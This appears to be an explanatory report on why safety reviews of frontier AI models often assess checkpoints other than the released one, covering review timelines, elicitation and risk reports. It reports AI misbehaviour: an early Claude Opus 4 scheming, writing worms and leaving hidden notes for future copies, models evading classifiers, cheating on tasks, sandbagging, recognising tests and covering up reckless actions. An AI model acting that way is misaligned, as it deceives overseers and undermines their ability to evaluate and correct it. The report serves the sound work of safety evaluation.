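# The timing mismatch between safety reviews and changing model checkpoints

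## Checkpoints, reviews and the decisions they inform

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as the latest in OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude series. Before a company releases one, its staff, usually with some outside testers, try to establish whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or taking actions that its operators never authorised. The pre-deployment assessment is all the testing, analysis and sign-off that a company means to finish before putting a model to use. A thorough assessment takes weeks, and developers often keep training the model in the meantime. By the time the testers finish, the version they examined may no longer be the one the company plans to release.

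### From training run to product

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs text through them. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. For Claude Opus 5 the material was a mix of public web data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its testing.)

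Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make its models reason at length before they answer. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Safety training uses similar methods to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the refusals. These steps don't always follow a strict order. OpenAI built Astra's rules for users under 18 into post-training, for example, so there may be no separate last stage at which a model becomes "safe".

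The developer then puts safeguards around the weights. Classifiers are separate systems that check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Monitoring checks the model's activity for misuse or unauthorised actions, and can alert a person to stop the work. A developer can also release one model as two products with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted organisations.

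A test of a product covers its model weights and safeguards together, and either can change without the other. The *Issue Brief* on pre-deployment testing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, recommends repeating safeguard tests if the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, fine-tunes the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

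### Checkpoints and the release candidate

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, or a "snapshot" in Anthropic's documents. Checkpoints let the developer measure progress and go back if something goes wrong. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how engineers manage reinforcement learning, describes the usual routine, in which they test successive checkpoints against a reference version under matched conditions, look for gains and for abilities that have got worse, and decide which version to keep. That version can then serve as the reference for the next round.

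Alongside the main series of checkpoints, Anthropic and OpenAI both make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, so that testers can see what the model is capable of. During development, a name like "Claude Opus 5" therefore refers to several related checkpoints.

The release candidate is the checkpoint that the company intends to release unless test results give it a reason not to. The company usually chooses it late in post-training, and can change its choice if a test reveals a fault or further training produces a better checkpoint.

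The assessed checkpoint is the version a given test ran on, and one assessment can involve several checkpoints. Anthropic tests multiple snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The published results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted in the system card.

Outsiders mostly have to trust such statements. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and tried to connect three things: the model name that customers' software receives from the provider, the snapshot described in the safety report, and the content policy that governs it. It found no provider for which all three could be connected, though Anthropic made part of the connection by naming the exact snapshot it had evaluated. The finding means that a customer could not have told whether a provider tested one version and served another. It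 does not show that any provider did so.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Safety tests measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone pushes it to, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, a model might be able to write working attack software but almost never attack anything unless asked.

Company safety policies depend mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The European Union's code of practice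 for general-purpose AI also asks companies to define tiers of risk by capability, and allows them to add propensity.

A low score on a capability test can mean that the model cannot do the task or that the tester failed to get it to try. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and fine-tuning to bring out a model's full ability, and it can decide the result. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, OpenAI reports, while the experts' consensus score, which OpenAI treats as a rough threshold, was 80%. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal and every partial, "safe" reply as correct. The second figure is deliberately pessimistic, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong. The two scores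 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the difference between them comes from safety training rather than knowledge of biology. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do, even with good elicitation.

Different safety tests call for different checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum places tests of maximum capability after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds safeguards, and tests of the safeguards after that. Some of the best evidence about capability therefore comes from a version the developer does not intend to release. The model's propensities are harder to measure early because the developer is still changing its behavior through training.

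### The parts of an assessment

Automated tests require the fewest resources of any part of a safety review, and developers can run them repeatedly during training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report of April 2025, describes how companies use them to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the company has already judged safe enough to release, the company may not need to test further. If it scores higher, the company looks for bottlenecks, the specific skills that experts believe would-be attackers need but lack, and tests whether the model provides them.

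In expert red-teaming, biologists or security specialists act as attackers and spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on whatever looks promising, which a fixed list of questions cannot do.

In an uplift trial, one group of volunteers works with the model and a control group works without it, perhaps with only a web search. Both attempt the same task, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol, and the difference in their success estimates how much the model helps. These trials measure the model's effect on people more directly than any benchmark, but they need recruits, supervision and often a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum calls such realistic studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests that companies might run them periodically, without tying each to a particular release. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the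 frontier.

External evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic ran most of the tests on its September 2026 models in-house, but it also gives outside evaluators versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and their findings contribute to the launch decision. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies, with little information and minimal time, can offer only basic assurance. On the paper's reading of the European code, a full assessment probably requires access to checkpoints, model variants and the model's written reasoning.

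Someone has to interpret test scores before they can support a conclusion. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose and why. Anthropic splits this work between two documents. A system card comes out with each new model and explains how that model changes the overall assessment of risk, while a Risk Report covers all the company's models and follows its own schedule.

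Internal critique and sign-off come last. The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers keep the people who run the tests separate from those who build the model, and that some also appoint reviewers to challenge the methods and conclusions. Named decision-makers then decide whether to go ahead and take formal responsibility for the remaining risk. Reviewers cannot challenge an argument until someone has written it, and nobody can finish writing it until the results are in. Review time, the period from an assessor's first access to a checkpoint until there is a conclusion that can inform a decision, is therefore longer than the tests.

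### Internal use and public release

An assessment has to inform both the decision to deploy a model internally and the later decision to deploy it externally. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often weeks before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of alignment tests (checks on whether it behaves as its developers intend) before staff could use it. The company then restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available internally as a coding agent.

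The two decisions call for somewhat different evidence. Misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern only when access is wide, so a company can assess it closer to public release. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a capacity for autonomous action or deception can matter while the model is still internal. So can abilities that would make the weights worth stealing. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR quotes, similarly requires safeguards before deployment for a "High" capability and during development for a "Critical" one, regardless of the company's release plans.

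Internal use also produces evidence for the later decision. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 while staff worked with it, and caught it occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. No test designer had to think of those situations in advance. But staff may be using one checkpoint while the company prepares another for customers, so this evidence can go out of date as well.

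### An invented timeline

Suppose a company gives checkpoint A to its testers in week 0 and continues training. In week 4 it saves checkpoint B, which is noticeably better at long programming tasks. The testers finish reviewing A in week 7. By then the company has chosen a third checkpoint, C, as its release candidate, and it releases C in week 8.

The company has to decide about C, but it reviewed A, a checkpoint with up to eight weeks less training that no customer will ever use. Nobody has been careless, and the review of A may be excellent. Whether its findings apply to C depends on what the extra training changed, which the review could not have measured.

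The review in the example takes seven weeks. Six to eight weeks is a working figure, not a measured industry average, for a thorough review that includes human studies, outside testing and a written argument. Most of the access periods that companies and evaluators have published are shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation by miclchen with spot checks, lists the longest documented access period for a recent model as about four weeks, though an outside tester's access is only one part of a review. The compilation also quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, which states that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" of the model, a real counterpart to checkpoint A.

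### Two other problems with safety tests

If the company had stopped training in week 0 and released A itself, there would be no timing mismatch, but two other weaknesses of safety testing would remain.

Some tests are poor however quickly they are run. OpenAI used to show its models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but this was supposed to be hidden from the models. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim checkpoints had inferred it from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". This helped persuade the company to retire the test. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 research paper in which Anthropic made a broader criticism, that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For example,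 a model may refuse a blunt request but comply after it has been rephrased several times.

The other weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It could deliberately underperform on a capability test, which is called sandbagging, or behave better than usual on a propensity test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI deliberately pushed it to do so. This is not evidence that Astra sandbagged its real assessment. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents for that model, notes much higher awareness of being tested and finds mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. Giving the testers checkpoint C instead of A would fix neither weakness, because a flawed test would still be flawed on C, and C might be better at recognising it as a test.

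## How long a review takes and where the time goes

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, according to miclchen. It worked on the evaluation for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, 22 days after receiving the checkpoint. It published its report on 7 August, after 28 days, on the same day OpenAI released the model.

Published figures for how long a review takes often mix three measurements. Access time is how long an assessor can use the model. Working time is how long the assessor spends on the evaluation. It may include preparation before access begins and analysis after it ends. Time to a published conclusion also includes writing, checks for confidential material and approval. A company can act on a conclusion before it is published, so the date that mattered for OpenAI's decision was probably 1 August.

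Two parties to the same evaluation can report different durations. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said METR's work took 15 days, while METR described it as three weeks. Perhaps METR counted preparation or writing that OpenAI left out.

A tester may work for only a small part of a long access period. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. OpenAI released the model on 13 May, so the access period ran for about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. Reviewers may also publish their results long after they do most of the testing. METR did most of its testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, but its list of reports, *Featured Research*, dates the result 4 April 2025, more than a month after Anthropic released the model.

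OpenAI gave exact dates for one outside test of GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not state how long it took. Citing the Financial Times, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the UK's AI Security Institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

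Anthropic's first risk report on sabotage took far longer than any of these outside tests. Bowman (2025), who led the work, said it took about six months in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published on 28 October 2025, about five months after the release of Claude Opus 4, the model it mainly covers.

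| Model and release | Assessor | Access time | Working time | Conclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 100+ outside red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI; miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | Testing ended 9 September | Published 12 September | miclchen; METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated | Published 27 February | miclchen; METR |
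| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | Published 4 April | miclchen; METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | Published 16 April | OpenAI; miclchen; METR |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, with METR as a reviewer | Developer's own model | About six months | Published 28 October | Bowman; Bowman and colleagues |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | Preliminary 1 August; published 7 August | miclchen; METR |
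| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | Preliminary 14 November; published 19 November | miclchen; METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | From 13 November | 8 days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | Not stated | In OpenAI's system card | OpenAI |
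| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Published 26 June | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None before release | None before release | None before release | Ticong |

Durations credited only to miclchen come from that compilation's quotations of system cards and evaluators' reports. Except for GPT-5.6 Sol, the table includes only assessments with a published duration, so it can't provide an industry average. The durations also don't decline steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and four weeks with GPT-5 the following year. The GPT-5 access period is the only recent one here that reaches the 20 business days recommended in the European code of practice.

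Testers can also have less time to test than the access period suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, according to Axios' July 2026 report *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A tester who reaches the cap on the second day may have to wait, even though the access period is still running.

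### Building the tests

Reviewers can do much of the preparation before a checkpoint arrives. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute tested whether a model would sabotage safety research if it worked inside an AI company. The institute built simulated scenarios in which the model acts as a research assistant there. Building these scenarios is slow, but the institute can reuse them, and it applied the method to four models.

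Reusing a test stops working once it is too easy for the models. OpenAI didn't run its professional-level hacking puzzles on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard GPT-5.5 had already mastered them. Harder replacements can be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a version of a cybersecurity benchmark around serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An evaluator with a one-week review window would have to start such a purchase before the window opens.

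Some tests have to wait until reviewers know what to measure. For GPT-4o, OpenAI first had experts look for unfamiliar risks in early checkpoints, then used their findings to create structured measurements and safeguards.

### Getting a meaningful result

Elicitation is hard to schedule because each improvement to the prompts or tools may reveal another to try. When METR evaluated o1-preview and o1-mini, small changes to the surrounding software raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR ran out of time before it could confidently estimate an upper limit on what the models could do.

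A model may also show a dangerous ability in only some attempts. The UK institute gave GPT-5.5 a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, testers would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success in three attempts (0.9³) and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten (0.9¹⁰). Testers with enough computing power can run many attempts at once, but those with a strict usage cap have to run them in sequence or run fewer. The institute also found that performance kept improving up to the largest computing allowance it tried, so its result may understate what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

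Someone then has to check that the scores measure what they are supposed to. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated often, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

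METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of its tasks may affect how often a model cheats. Rewriting the tasks and running them again might have produced a clearer answer, but it would have taken more time.

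Comparisons with people also add delay. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.5's performance on sabotage tasks with results from human participants. An evaluator can collect such results in advance and reuse them for several models, but an uplift trial can't begin until the volunteers have the model. Expert probing also has to wait for the model. SecureBio's staff held open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5 to see whether it would give practical help with dangerous biology, and each conversation depended on the model's previous answers.

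### Gathering facts inside the company

Tests can show that a model is capable of something harmful, but whether the model could succeed inside a company also depends on who would notice and how quickly they could stop it. Anthropic examined this question in its sabotage risk report, which covers harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative, such as tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights.

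Bowman says the team had expected to make three largely separate arguments: the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it had no intention of committing it, and staff would catch any attempt. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do considerable harm. The team found no sign of lasting malicious aims, but couldn't rule out rare cases where an unusual situation made the model behave badly. Anthropic also lacked some of the monitoring needed to guarantee that staff would catch an attempt.

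The authors identified nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and supported their case against each with dozens of smaller claims. They spent most of the last several months gathering information for these claims. For example, they needed to know who would see it if the model did something strange, whether an automated system would alert someone, and how fast that person would respond. Answering such questions for many scenarios meant talking to hundreds of people. In two or three of the nine cases, the argument depended on a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking.

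The six-month figure is one participant's estimate for a first attempt, and Bowman expected later reports to go faster. The authors also chose to put completeness ahead of speed. Even so, faster testing alone would not have saved much time. By Bowman's account, the missing facts were about Anthropic's staff and systems, and running Claude Opus 4 through another benchmark would not have supplied them.

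Outside evaluators need some of the same information. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. Updating should take less time than starting again, as long as someone checks what has changed.

### Writing, critique and approval

METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which works independently of the authors, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Both saw evidence that Anthropic did not publish, and the report went through several rounds of revision. Setting up METR's review also took time, because Anthropic and METR needed a few attempts to settle what METR should ask for, how to share files and what sort of response METR should write.

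Both review teams accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but at the end of the process they still disagreed with parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues believed more discussion could have resolved some of these disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

Publication requires another set of checks. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's account before it was published. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and reports that none of its conclusions changed. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

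Inside a company, reviewers can work from test results and internal reports, so the public document can come after their decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini and judged that neither model reached a "High" capability threshold. For GPT-5.5, the group considered an internal version of the report on cyber safeguards. A company may also keep correcting the public document after releasing it. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings.

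### What parallel work and automation can shorten

Some of this work can happen at the same time. Five outside bodies assessed different aspects of GPT-5.5, including biology, hacking and deception, and a biology tester doesn't need to wait for a hacking result. Staff can gather facts about monitoring and security while the tests run, or before the checkpoint exists, but they first need a reasonably settled list of dangers to know which facts to look for. Reviewers can start reading an early draft before the last results arrive.

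Fixing a safeguard follows a stricter sequence, in which testers find a weakness, developers repair it, and testers try again. The UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the version it gave the institute for the second check had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify the final protections. OpenAI reported that those protections blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. The repair may well have been sound, but in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that it worked.

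*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. People involved said that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's article on the same story, reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days to evaluate o3. Sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests.

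The figures of six months and a few days may not be directly comparable, because the first describes a whole testing programme and the second may describe the time individual testers received. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted at least 15 days. But OpenAI's reply didn't address the whole complaint. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, developers fine-tune a model on specially prepared data to see how dangerous it could become. Automation can run an existing test quickly, but someone still has to prepare the data and consult outside experts.

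Using an AI system to review material can be very useful where the bottleneck is reading. METR reported spending three weeks on each of o3 and GPT-5, but it got a better-supported answer on whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. With o3, METR saw no sign of this in the model's outputs but warned that outputs alone might not reveal it. With GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also detected many cases of cheating. In comments quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited greater access and better evaluation methods with making the work more meaningful than METR's earlier evaluations.

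Automating tests saves less time when testing is a small part of the review. Suppose a seven-week review includes two weeks of running tests, and the other work has to happen before or after them. Even if the tests were instantaneous, the review would still take five weeks. To finish sooner, the company would have to collect information in advance, involve reviewers earlier or accept a narrower conclusion.

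### One model, reviewed too quickly and too late

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of the launch on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Withholding an assessment was more honest than giving a confident verdict based on weak evidence, but Anthropic had to decide on the launch without Apollo's judgement.

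More thorough work came out after the launch. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the model's release, while the Opus 4 report came out about five months after that model's release. These dates don't show how long the Opus 4.6 report took to prepare, but the shorter gap fits Bowman's expectation that later reports could build on the first. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report followed on 12 March.

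On 8 May METR published its review of another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. The review looked at whether Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had judged the risk very low, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

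On the original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May it agreed, because its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it having done so. The review found real faults in the argument, but Opus 4.6 had already been available for three months. Nobody could have known when Anthropic decided to release the model that those months would pass without such reports.

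## How much a model can change during a review

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published on 8 May 2026, covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic staff had been using a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, since 24 February, and in April the company offered it to selected partners for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic could not use the review to judge whether Mythos Preview could automate research.

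### Four kinds of change

A company can replace the reviewed model with a different one, as Anthropic did here. It can also make the same model more capable, change how it tends to behave, or alter the safeguards and instructions around it.

Added capability means the model can do something the assessed checkpoint could not. Further reinforcement learning is a common cause, but a new tool or more compute can have the same effect without changing the weights. Small gains matter most near a capability threshold. For example, a model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may be of little use to a novice, but may become very dangerous once it can carry out the remaining step.

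A model's propensities can change even if its abilities do not. If a developer rewards a coding model for finishing its tasks, a later checkpoint might be no better at programming but more willing to delete a file that is in its way. Training can also make a model more careful, which is one purpose of safety training.

A developer can change a model's safeguards or system prompt without changing its weights. An engineer may be able to do this in minutes, and customers may not notice. A configuration problem in the safeguards spoiled the UK AI Security Institute's second check of GPT-5.5, so having the right weights would not have helped the institute.

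When a company replaces a model, the reviewers' findings about the old one may all still be true, but they matter less because the new model is now in use and nobody has reviewed it.

Different changes affect different parts of a safety argument such as the one in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4. A gain in ability weakens the claim that the model is incapable of serious sabotage, a change in propensities weakens the claim that it is not inclined to attempt it, and a change in monitoring weakens the claim that someone would notice. Replacing the model puts both of the first two claims in doubt. The reviewers' findings about Anthropic's staff, file permissions and alarms could still hold if the company kept those arrangements and the new model was no better at evading them.

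### When the review causes the change

When developers change a model's weights to fix faults that testers find, they create a new checkpoint. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered. It tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against releasing that version, internally or externally. Anthropic executives acknowledged the behaviour but said the latest model was safe after further adjustments and precautions, according to a Bengali news report on the launch, বং-সময় সংবাদ's *অ্যানথ্রোপিকের এআই গবেষকদের প্রতি ঝুঁকিপূর্ণ কৌশলগুলি প্রদর্শন করে*.

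Apollo's most alarming findings therefore describe a version that Anthropic later changed. If Apollo had found nothing wrong, Anthropic would have had less reason to change the model, and the review might have matched the released version more closely. The more serious the fault a review finds, the less likely the company is to release the checkpoint that was reviewed, because freezing the model to keep the review current would also leave the fault in place.

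In the earlier invented timeline, the testers finish reviewing checkpoint A in week 7. Suppose they warn the company in week 3 that A gives dangerous help with hacking, and the developers train the model to refuse. The final review may then describe a fault that checkpoint C no longer has. The fix may also have affected behaviour the testers had already checked. For example, the model may now refuse legitimate security work, or may have learned to refuse only requests that resemble the testers' own.

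If bad behaviour disappears from the tests after training, a successful fix is hard to recognise because the training may have removed only the signs of the behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

### Six or eight weeks of growth

Published trends give a rough idea of how much added capability to expect. The best-known trend uses METR's time horizon, which is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate the horizon, METR runs the model on tasks of different lengths, most of them in software, and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

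METR's first published estimate was that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts it at roughly four months.

If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t days. With a doubling time of four months (about 122 days), the factor for a six-week (42-day) review is 2^(42/122), or about 1.27. The table gives the same calculation for other review times, including the six months that Anthropic's first sabotage report took.

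| Review time | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.17 times | 1.24 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.27 times | 1.39 times |
| 8 weeks | 1.37 times | 1.55 times |
| 26 weeks | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

If the best model had a ten-hour horizon at the start of an eight-week review, then on this trend the best model at the end would have a horizon of about 13.7 to 15.5 hours. A developer can use such a rate to set a safety margin but should be careful about applying the trend to its own checkpoints.

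METR's trend compares successive finished models, often from different companies, rather than checkpoints from a single training run. Much of the improvement between models may come from new pretraining, which a company doesn't repeat while making final adjustments to a release candidate. In that case, the table would overstate how much a model changes during a review. But if the testers receive a checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning, most of the improvement may still be to come, and the table could understate the change.

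Progress from one model to the next is also uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains over earlier models were above its previous trend, so a prediction based on that trend would have been too low. The trend may also be getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

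The expected growth during a review is small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement. Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The model had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, so METR had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, while the table's growth figures for eight weeks are 1.37 and 1.55. METR could therefore measure one checkpoint before a review and another after it, and miss real growth of that size. Running both checkpoints on the same tasks would help, because some of the error would affect both scores similarly. It would help less if both checkpoints could already solve nearly all the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,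 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Differences between versions of one model

Mythos Preview provides some evidence about how versions of one model differ. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, exactly six weeks after staff received the first early version.

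Most of Anthropic's own results in that document come from the final snapshot, but several external tests used earlier versions. The most severe incidents also came mostly from earlier versions. Anthropic was concerned about rare cases in which the model acted recklessly or destructively while pursuing a user's goal, and it investigated instances of the model covering up what it had done. Anthropic still judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on essentially all available measures.

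If the model was still gaining ability, outside capability tests on an earlier version would tend to understate what the final version could do. But if later training made the model more careful, the early incidents would make the final version look more reckless than it was.

The small number of severe incidents from the final version doesn't establish that later training worked, because staff may have used that version less. If a model does something reckless once in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no incident in 1,000 tasks is about 90% (0.9999^1,000), so a clean record over that many tasks would be weak evidence of improvement. The behavioural tests of the final snapshot are better evidence, because Anthropic could design them to provoke the behaviour many times.

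Those tests become harder to interpret if the model gets better at recognising them. In a joint study from September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between versions of the same model during one experimental training run.

Early in that run, the model seldom gave any sign that it suspected a test. By the end it did so about a fifth of the time, and in those cases it might have behaved well because it thought someone was watching. A good score on a propensity test late in the run would therefore be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use than the same score early on.

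The study covers one experimental run, so it doesn't provide a rate for commercial models. A model can recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else, so a rise in test awareness doesn't mean the model became more harmful. The 20.6% would also leave out any cases where the model suspected a test without giving any sign of it.

### Replacement during METR's study of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal research for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. It published the public version of its findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026.

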